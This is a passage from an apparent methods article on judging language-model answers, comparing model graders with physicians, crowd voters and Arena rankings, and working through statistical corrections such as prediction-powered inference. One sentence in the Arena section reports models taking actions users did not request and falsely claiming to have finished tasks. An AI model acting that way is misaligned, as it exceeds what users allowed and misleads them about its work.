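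Some of the graders' errors may be reasonable judgements of unclear cases. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed with each other. The people who labelled the texts also had different levels of expertise. Teaching assistants, for example, labelled the chemistry answers. But even if the graders' judgement is sometimes better than the human label, their agreement with each other does not show that people share that judgement.

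An automated grader can avoid the errors that others share. The second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave exactly the human mark on 51.0% of the essay ratings, almost as often as one human rater agreed with the others (51.4%). The language models did so on 14% to 30%. But an evaluator can only find out that one grader is better than the rest by comparing them all with human marks.

### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

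If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and rewriting it seems an easy way to improve the rubric without asking people. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026. They split rubrics into single clauses and had five models apply them to a small set of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then used the graders' explanations to rewrite the clauses that had caused the most disagreement. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

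The largest effect was on news summaries that three experts had rated. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of graders, and Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of summaries by the graders' average scores matches the ranking by the experts' average scores. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Rubric | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
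| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the contested clauses clearly raised agreement among the graders but had no detectable effect on agreement with the experts. The true change in tau could plausibly lie between −0.037 and 0.021, so a small gain or loss remains possible. On medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. This is unsurprising for the medical set, where the rewriting affected only 15% of the cases.

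Han and Kim offer a convincing explanation. Suppose a clause says that a summary should contain only important information, and the graders disagree about whether background facts are important. The rewriting model can change the clause to exclude background facts, and all five graders will then follow the new wording. If the experts had counted background facts as important, the graders now agree on the wrong rule. The graders' disagreement can show which clause is unclear, but only people can say what that clause was supposed to mean.

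Two graders can also agree because both misread the same instruction. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked this criterion as met for a reply that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. Haiku did so after correctly explaining that the reply failed the criterion.

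Other changes to rubrics have worked better. According to Han and Kim, earlier studies found that graders tend to agree more with people when given representative examples, added context or a separate request for each criterion, and less when rubrics are more complex. Checking such changes against experts need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about $221 for three legal experts to mark six models' answers to 50 questions, slightly less than the $237 Han and Kim spent on their graders' 129,770 verdicts.

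### Human ratings and leaderboard standing

Even when people do the grading, the result depends on what they are asked to compare. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people from technical and other professions to rate ten models' answers to 62 open-ended questions. The raters compared each answer with a reference that experts had written and gave it 1 to 5 points for faithfulness. The study converts a rating into a distance:

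deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

It calls this distance between an answer and the reference "response drift", although the measure doesn't track change over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47% and Gemini 3 Flash 49%. The other eight models, including GPT-5.2, were between 78% and 81%, which corresponds to an average rating below 2.

Automated measures of text similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 percentage points apart in the ratings but only 1.2 points apart on the similarity measures. This adds to the evidence against using similarity metrics for open-ended answers, but it does not support the paper's broader conclusion that only human evaluation can detect the differences, because the comparison did not include a model grader.

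The paper finds a division between two leading models and the rest, and contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, which shows no such division. It argues that Arena voters respond to fluency and formatting, while the paper's raters looked at content. That may be part of the reason, but nobody voted on the answers to these 62 questions, so the different questions and raters could also explain it.

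The use of a single reference is another possible cause. A correct answer can receive a low rating if it makes different points from the reference, and it would be odd for eight leading models to give mostly poor answers. The researchers reply that style alone cannot explain the division, because the references were all similar in style, yet the gap between the two groups ranged from 0 to 73 points across questions. Differences in content between equally valid answers could still produce this pattern.

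The blinding was also weaker than in GDPval. Participants put the questions to all ten models themselves and saved the answers, then rated them without the models' names, so some may have remembered which model wrote what. The researchers suggest using several valid references per question and testing both methods on the same questions. The paper's explanation would be much more convincing if the two leading models kept their advantage with several references but lost it when people voted on the same answers.

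## Where human judgement falls short

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI collected to check HealthBench's grader. The analysis counts "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and splits each verdict into parts:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

The physician term is positive for a generally lenient physician, and the criterion term is positive for a criterion that most answers meet. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

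Dropping the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders are not the main cause of disagreement.

The paper attributes the remaining 82% of the variance to chance and to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. But its model has no term for the quality of an answer, so that 82% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. A rough calculation can separate these differences from disagreement between physicians. For a yes-or-no verdict, the chance that two physicians disagree about a case is twice the variance of the verdicts on it. They disagree about 22% of the time, so the variance within a case is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for leniency, nearly 60 of the 82 points are disagreement and the rest are real differences between answers.

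Almost nothing predicted which cases physicians would disagree about. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and a program that used the length and wording of the criteria and answers did little better than chance. The type of uncertainty in the question made the clearest difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

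Physicians can perhaps agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled, but disagree about how it should handle a missing detail. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may insist that the model ask for it, while another may accept general advice. Adding the age to the question would probably reduce the disagreement, but the test would no longer measure whether the model asks for it. The reduction would also be small, because the distinction between unsettled evidence and missing details explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

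### Repeated grading in China and Japan

*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba, had two groups of physicians mark 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in specialist training. The second had 45 physicians, who were more senior. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. These figures compare whole groups and don't show how consistent any individual physician was.

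Many disputes were about whether general advice satisfied a specific criterion. In one case, a patient with diabetes had dizziness, chest tightness and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the warning signs but left several required instructions vague, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement between the two groups on its answer, measured by macro F1, was 0.253, which is worse than coin flips would usually produce, compared with 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case.

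Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall agreement, which the study links to answers of this kind. The number of physicians may also have contributed. The second group used more than 20 physicians for each of the four models with the highest agreement, and 12 or fewer for each of the others. With fewer physicians, one physician's habits could affect more of the verdicts.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines with Japanese ones. Two physicians then judged one model's answer to each conversation and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. In the original HealthBench, raw agreement was slightly higher, but kappa was just under 0.4 because physicians mostly chose "met".

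Disagreements about single criteria add up to differences in an answer's overall score. The two Japanese physicians' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. One physician's score for one answer is therefore a rough measurement, although an average over many answers is more precise.

### How adjudication makes one grade from two

Most benchmarks need a single reference grade. In adjudication, someone reviews the cases where experts disagree and decides which verdict to keep. Hisada and colleagues did this themselves, with the physicians on the team taking the lead, and then compared nine model graders with the result:

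| Comparison | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| One physician with the other | 0.756 |
| Nine model graders with the adjudicated reference | 0.795–0.851 |
| First physician with the adjudicated reference | 0.858 |
| Second physician with the adjudicated reference | 0.898 |

All nine graders seem to beat the physicians if the first row is the standard. But adjudication settles each dispute in favour of one physician or the other, so the physicians' average agreement with the reference should be about

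75.6% + 24.4% / 2 = 87.8%

The average of the last two rows is also 0.878. The physicians' scores rose 12 points although their judgement did not improve, and the best model grader scores slightly below both physicians against the same reference. This comparison unfairly favours the physicians because their own verdicts went into the reference. A fair test would need another physician who had no part in making the reference.

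Adjudication can correct mistakes in a rubric. Hisada and colleagues found two conflicting criteria in a HealthBench question about a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant. One gave 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose, and the other deducted 10 for recommending such a change without consulting her psychiatrist. The original rubric had combined the views of several physicians without resolving the conflict. The Japanese team changed both criteria to deduct points.

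When physicians disagree and one is overruled, the final grade doesn't record the dispute. A model that agrees with the overruled physician gets the same mark as one that makes an obvious mistake. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same objection to labels decided by majority vote, using the example of bone marrow samples, which specialists often read differently. A system that matches 94% of such labels is not necessarily right about 94% of the patients.

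The lost information can be impossible to recover. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) describes a mushroom dataset that labels every species as edible or poisonous but doesn't record which were of unknown edibility. Publishing the individual verdicts beside the adjudicated one would prevent this loss with almost no extra work.

### Why a model grader can seem better than an expert

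Averaging experts' grades creates a similar illusion. Suppose that any two experts' scores correlate at ρ, and a model grader's scores correlate with a single expert's at r. If the experts are interchangeable, the grader's correlation with the average of k experts is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If the grader's correlation with a single expert (r) and the correlation between two experts (ρ) are both 0.5, the grader is as good as an expert by this measure. Its correlation with the average of three experts is higher, at 0.61, because averaging cancels some of the experts' individual errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a real case in which switching from a single expert to an average raised a correlation from 0.418 to 0.519.

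The fair comparison gives the human the same advantage. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, left out each human rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. They applied this to existing ratings of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change, and of how readable some code was. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

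| What the raters judged | Humans with each other | Model grader with the human median | Left-out human with the median of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a commit message explains the reason for the change | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| How readable the code is | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In both rows, the model grader looks better than humans until the last column is added. This removes the apparent evidence that experts are worse, but it does not prove that they are better, because the remaining gaps are small or uncertain and the raters were volunteers and students. The graders in the table are GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement, but He and colleagues reused the prompts written for the older models, which may have limited the newer models' performance.

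Looking only at disputed items causes a further distortion. On code summaries that three people had rated differently, GPT-4-turbo matched the median far better than the people matched each other. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo did under the same conditions, because any third rater looks good on items chosen for the disagreement between the other two.

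A grader can also match individual experts better than the experts match each other, without any averaging. If one expert gives an answer 2 points and another gives it 4, a grader that gives it 3 is one point from each, while the experts are two points apart. ClinConsensus trained a small model on physicians' verdicts. The model's macro F1 was 0.844 with the first group of physicians and 0.808 with the second, higher than the 0.772 between the two groups, probably because it had learned what a typical physician would decide.

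When experts make independent mistakes, a grader whose scores fall in the middle of theirs has an advantage, because the middle is then closer to the truth. But if most experts share a mistake, such as not noticing that a treatment guideline has changed, the grader that matches them best will reward outdated advice. And if one expert gives an answer a 2 and another gives it a 4 because they follow different but defensible schools of thought, a 3 may not reflect either view.

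### Inconsistency, shifting criteria and cost

Experts also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of fixes that their projects had already merged. They may have been inconsistent in the same way, or stricter than their colleagues. Fatigue could cause some of this inconsistency, but HealthBench can't be used to measure how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. Including a few unannounced repeats in each grading session would measure inconsistency, and comparing early repeats with late ones would help to reveal fatigue.

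Graders may interpret a criterion differently as they see more answers. A physician may accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as emergency advice until another answer lists the exact symptoms to watch for. The Japanese physicians reviewed the wording of the criteria in the same session as they graded, and for 6.4% of the criteria, at least one physician asked for changes. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that their reference grades therefore do not come from an independent panel using a finished rubric. Testing the rubric on practice answers and freezing it before grading would avoid the problem.

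The need for expert time limits all of these remedies. The Japanese team paid about 11,000 yen per conversation for an hour of physicians' time, of which it budgeted 15 minutes for each reviewer. With about 13 criteria per conversation, each reviewer's verdict on a criterion cost roughly 200 yen, or more than a dollar, although this also covered reviewing the wording. A verdict from Gemini 3.8 Flash cost less than a tenth of a cent. Writing cases takes even longer than reviewing them. ClinConsensus needed 8 to 16 hours of physicians' work for each of its 2,500 cases, about 30,000 hours in total.

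Spending more on graders helps least when the work exceeds their own ability. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians found that these met only 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 models met 40% to 52% on the full benchmark, as scored by a model grader that was stricter than either group of physicians. As on HealthBench Professional, the physicians may have scored lower because they wrote less. Even so, physicians now grade answers that cover more than their own would have.

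Experts can check whether an answer recommends a particular blood test. Finding a subtle error in an argument they could not have produced is much harder, and a confident explanation may persuade them that there is no error. More time and access to the literature help, as does splitting the work into claims that a specialist can check separately.

### What public voters judge well

Public voters are far cheaper than experts, but they can agree with each other without agreeing with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of the same news summaries. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the others at about 0.6, yet the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.07. Random carelessness can't explain this gap, because careless raters would not have agreed with each other so well.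 The crowd also did not simply prefer longer summaries.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed widely on single items but ranked a handful of models in the same order, and warns that their rankings would probably differ on a longer leaderboard. Three model graders in the study agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. A model grader can therefore look better when checked against crowdworkers than when checked against experts.

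The largest public vote takes place on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. Users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and Arena turns the votes into Elo-like ratings. Voters ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while an outside expert has to guess. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the original Arena paper found the votes agreed with expert judgement.

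However, voters may not know whether an answer is true. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confidence and formatting, and cites a winning answer that invented a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Two people picking winners at random would disagree half the time, so taken at face value, 52% means that the votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, and the result depends heavily on which votes Surge AI chose and how it treated ties.

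Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version and changed its rules.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

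Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought that Arena showed them too rarely. They mainly complained that a few developers could test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Selection of this kind raises scores even if every variant is equally good. If 27 identical variants each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena replied that any developer may test several variants, that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrinks as new votes come in after release. New votes do remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing, out of 27 variants, the one whose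 style voters like best.

The two sides also disagreed about data:

- **Share of comparisons.** Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, since the critics had counted another 29.7% separately for models whose weights are public but which are not fully open-source.
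- **Training on Arena data.** In the critics' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model grader, so the experiment does not show how public votes would change.
- **Removed models.** Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list contained 47. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

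Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes a public list of retired models. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. The critics had wanted Arena to publish every score and strictly limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time.

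Close rankings can be fragile even without any selection. MIT's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* describes a test of how rankings change when a small part of the data is removed. One ranking with more than 57,000 votes depended on a few of them.

Arena now has a commercial stake in its reputation. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, and that Arena sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. Arena has added a ranking for behaviour that voters can easily miss when choosing the response they prefer, such as taking actions the user didn't request or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

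*SciArena* (2025) also uses pairwise votes, but its voters are researchers. In its first phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. They are better able than the general public to notice a misread study, though the disagreements among physicians suggest that these researchers will often differ too about which answer is better.

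## Estimating a score from few expert grades and many automated ones

Expert grades are scarce and automated ones are biased, but a team can combine them to offset both problems. Suppose a team has 2,200 answers from one model and wants to know what share experts would pass. It can pay experts to grade 200 answers chosen at random. A model grader can mark all 2,200 for a few dollars, but it may be too lenient or too strict.

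On the 2,000 answers that no expert sees, the grader passes 1,480, or 74%. On the other 200, both sets of verdicts are available:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader passes | 114 | 30 | 144 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The experts pass 60% of these answers and the grader passes 72%, so the grader is too lenient. The calculations below treat the expert verdicts as correct, although experts make mistakes too.

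### Correcting the grader's average

Let H be 1 if experts pass an answer and 0 if they fail it, and let A be the same for the automated grader. For every answer, H = A + (H − A). The average of H, which is the pass rate the team wants, therefore equals the average of A plus the average of H − A. The team can estimate the average of A from the large set and the average of H − A from the expert sample:

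estimate = average of A over the N answers without expert grades + average of H − A over the n answers with them

In the example, this gives 74% + (60% − 72%) = 62%. It is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

The two averages come from separate sets of answers, so their variances add:

variance = Var(A) / N + Var(H − A) / n

A is 1 for 74% of the answers, so its variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. H − A is −1 for the 30 answers that only the grader passed, +1 for the six that only the experts passed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 36/200 − 0.12² = 0.166. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

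√(0.192 / 2,000 + 0.166 / 200) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

The experts' 200 grades alone give an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 3.5 points. The correction is more precise because H − A has a lower variance than H (0.166 against 0.24).

A worse grader can make the estimate less precise. If the grader wrongly passed 15% of all answers and wrongly failed another 15%, the variance of H − A would be 0.30 and the standard error would rise to 4.0 points, so the team would do better to use the expert grades alone.

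Nearly 90% of the variance in the example comes from the expert sample, so even unlimited automated grades would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points.

### Why the expert sample must be random

The correction works only if the grader overestimates the score by about as much on the 200 answers as on the other 2,000. Suppose the grader also gives a confidence level for each answer, and that it overestimates the score by 22 points on the less confident half of the answers and by 2 points on the other half. This averages to the 12 points in the example.

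A team that wants its experts to concentrate on difficult cases might send them 145 answers from the half where the grader is less confident and 55 from the other half. The average difference between grader and experts would then be (145 × 22 + 55 × 2) / 200 = 16.5 points, and the corrected pass rate would drop from 62% to 57.5%.

The team can correct this by weighting each half by its true share, which gives ½ × 22 + ½ × 2 = 12 points. Answers can therefore have different chances of going to an expert, as long as the team knows those chances and none is zero.

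*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds another condition, that the grader must be independent of the answers used to correct it. A team can easily break this condition by accident. If the team rewrites the grader's instructions until the grader agrees with the experts on these 200 answers, the grader will look more accurate there than it is on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small. Tuning the grader therefore requires a separate set of expert grades.

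### Choosing how much weight to give the grader

The plain correction relies fully on the grader, however good or bad it is. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that adjusts this:

estimate = average of H over n + λ × (average of A over N − average of A over n)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses the experts alone, and with λ = 1, it is the plain correction. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because both averages of A estimate the same quantity and their difference is zero apart from chance. The weight affects only the variance, which is lowest at

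λ = Cov(H, A) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(A))

The covariance Cov(H, A) measures how much the two verdicts vary together. In the example it is 114/200 − 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.138, and the variance of A in the expert sample is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202, so λ is about 0.62. The estimate becomes 60% + 0.62 × (74% − 72%) = 61.2%, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a simpler calculation gives the same estimate. Experts passed 79.2% of the answers that the grader passed (114 of 144) and 10.7% of those it failed (6 of 56). Over all 2,200 answers, the grader passed 1,624 and failed 576. The expected number of passes from experts is

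1,624 × 79.2% + 576 × 10.7% ≈ 1,347, or 61.2% of 2,200

The grader therefore helps as long as its verdicts sort the answers into groups that experts pass at different rates, and the bigger the difference between those rates, the more it helps. Even a grader that usually gave the opposite verdict to the experts would be useful.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, give a formula that is convenient for planning. If experts grade a share π of all the answers, and ρ is the correlation between the expert and automated verdicts, each expert grade is worth

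gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π) × ρ²)

expert grades without the grader's help. In the example, π is 9% and ρ² is 0.39, so the gain is 1.56 and the 200 expert grades are as precise as about 310. Unlimited automated grades would raise this only to about 330.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports gains of this size in a test of shopping search, which estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-graded queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 more queries lowered it to 3.50, about what 48 human-graded queries would have given.

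Sonnet's grades cost $946, but most of that spending added little precision. Automated grades for 3,000 queries, 100 times the number graded by humans, gave almost the same precision. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reached 3.86 points for $79.

Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, using 8,400 automated labels and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. An A/B test, in which different users get different versions, confirmed the ranking.

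### Correcting by the grader's error rates

Another method starts from the two kinds of mistake a grader can make. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, here 114/120 = 0.95. Its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 50/80 = 0.625. If the true pass rate is θ, the grader passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so its own pass rate p is

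p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.74 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.365 / 0.575 = 63.5%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on correcting the results of screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their variance formula gives a standard error of 4.4 points here.

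| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader alone | 74% | 1.0 |
| Experts alone | 60% | 3.5 |
| Plain correction | 62% | 3.0 |
| Correction with tuned weight | 61.2% | 2.8 |
| Correction by error rates | 63.5% | 4.4 |

The grader alone has the smallest standard error and the worst estimate, because a standard error covers chance and not bias.

The error-rate correction gives a less precise estimate than the expert grades alone. Dividing by 0.575 magnifies every uncertainty, including the uncertainty about the error rates. The formula also leaves out the most direct evidence, that experts passed 60% of a random sample.

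Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats the experts' grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even at a 50% pass rate, the most favourable case. If both are 90%, the formula does better for pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the formula to do better, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

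With a random sample of the answers in question, the tuned weight is therefore the better choice. The error-rate correction becomes useful when the expert grades come from a different mix of answers. Suppose the team reuses its 200 expert grades for a harder set of questions, on which only 30% of the answers are good. With the same error rates, the grader passes 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.375 = 54.8% of them. The three corrections give:

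- 42.8% with the plain correction, which still subtracts 12 points
- 49% with the tuned weight, which relies more on the old expert average
- 30% with the error rates, which is correct

The grader overstated the score by 12 points on the old answers and by almost 25 points on the new ones. It passes bad answers at the same rate as before, but more of the new answers are bad.

### When error rates do not carry over

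The result of 30% depends on the grader having the same error rates on both sets of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether error rates carry over from one model's answers to another's. The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, and measured a grader's quality as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is the number that the formula divides by. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

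| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, were far worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Gemma 4 may make the same mistakes as Gemma 3, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large shows it too. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both Gemma 3 and Qwen, one of the comparisons indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better.

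A low J magnifies such mistakes. When J is 0.18, an error of 2 points in the grader's expected pass rate becomes an error of 11 points in the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates could make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The tuned weight did better because it uses separate expert grades for each model.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for every model and reporting how much it differs between them. This requires expert grades for each model, so a team saves less expert grading than it might expect, at least until it has shown that its automated grader is stable.

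Error rates do show what is wrong with a grader, which a single weight does not. In the worked example, the grader rarely rejects good work but misses three bad answers in eight. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. If the limit is 50%, a model exactly at the limit would lead this grader to fail

0.50 × 0.625 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 33.8% of the answers

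To keep the risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit to 5%, the share of answers the grader fails must be lower still. The threshold would be 32.0% if the error rates were known exactly, but it drops to 28.7% because they were estimated from only 200 answers. The grader failed 26% of the 2,000 answers, so the model passes.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered inference is better than their method at detecting that a model meets the limit. They accept this disadvantage because their method also helps a team choose a grader.

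### Choosing which answers experts see

A team can gain precision by sending experts more of the answers on which their grades reveal the most. In stratified sampling, it divides the answers into groups, or strata, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size. The best number of expert grades for a group is proportional to

size of the group × standard deviation of H − A within it

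If the grader in the earlier example disagrees with experts on 4% of the answers in the confident half and 32% in the other, the standard deviations are about 0.20 and 0.52. The best split of 200 expert grades is therefore 55 in the confident half and 145 in the other. This split gave a wrong result without weights, but with them it lowers the standard error of the plain correction from 3.0 to 2.7 points.

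A team won't know these standard deviations in advance, so it needs a small pilot sample to estimate them or a rough guide such as the grader's confidence. It should still send experts some of the answers graded with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch showed that automated graders can be confidently wrong about the same answers, and only a human grade would reveal those errors.

For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues suggest choosing how many good and bad answers to include by starting with about ten of each, then taking more of the rest from whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In the worked example, their rule gives 102 good and 98 bad answers, compared with 120 and 80 in the random sample. The standard error barely changes, from 4.4 to 4.3 points.

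*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* calculates an upper limit on how many human grades a team needs to establish how well an automated grader agrees with people. It also looks for a principled way to choose which answers people should grade.

Estimating a score for each subgroup takes far more expert grades than estimating an overall average. If 200 grades cover ten subjects equally, each subject gets 20, and the standard error for a subject with a 60% pass rate is 11 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues start from the experts' average within each subject and adjust it using several automated signals, such as a grader's scores, the tested model's stated confidence and disagreement between differently worded grading prompts. Their method learns separate weights for each subject, so a signal can count heavily in algebra and hardly at all in geometry.

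Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks. These are much larger than the gain in the worked example, probably because several signals together can predict whether an answer is correct far better than one grader's verdict.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that automated grades can do little to reduce the number of expert grades needed when a new model is better than the available graders, which is when people most want that reduction.

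The proof first shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method can beat the tuned weight, so the gain can never exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). The further assumption is that the grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model itself is correct. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so the gain is at most 2, and 200 expert grades are never worth more than 400, however many automated grades a team adds.

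For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the grader agrees with experts on 90 of the 100. A program that passed every answer would also agree on 90, but it would provide no information. The most useful grader with this level of agreement catches all ten bad answers but also fails ten good ones, so only half the answers it fails are bad. For this grader, ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8.

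High agreement between the automated grader and experts doesn't guarantee that fewer expert grades will be needed, or that the grader's bias is small. A grader that agrees with experts 85% of the time can score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low, so it could reverse a difference of nearly 30 points between them.

The proof assumes that:

- experts grade a uniformly random sample
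- the team corrects each model's score separately
- the method is unbiased and makes no use of what the questions are about
- grading a task is about as hard as doing it

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid. Checking one criterion on a physician's rubric is much easier than writing a full medical answer, and a specialised grader may be better at judging a task than the tested model is at doing it. Dorner and colleagues also prove more generally that if the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the gain from the tuned weight is at most a factor of 2/ε. A grader that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could therefore multiply the value of expert grades by up to eight.

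Weaker models are also easier to grade. In tests on MMLU, the gain rose above two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chat questions, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts never reached two. Using a grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increases the gain somewhat. When Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities were used, the gain was slightly above two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

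Stratified sampling can in principle avoid the limit, because the assumption about the grader may not hold within some groups. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a grader to a stratified expert sample rarely more than doubled the sample's value.

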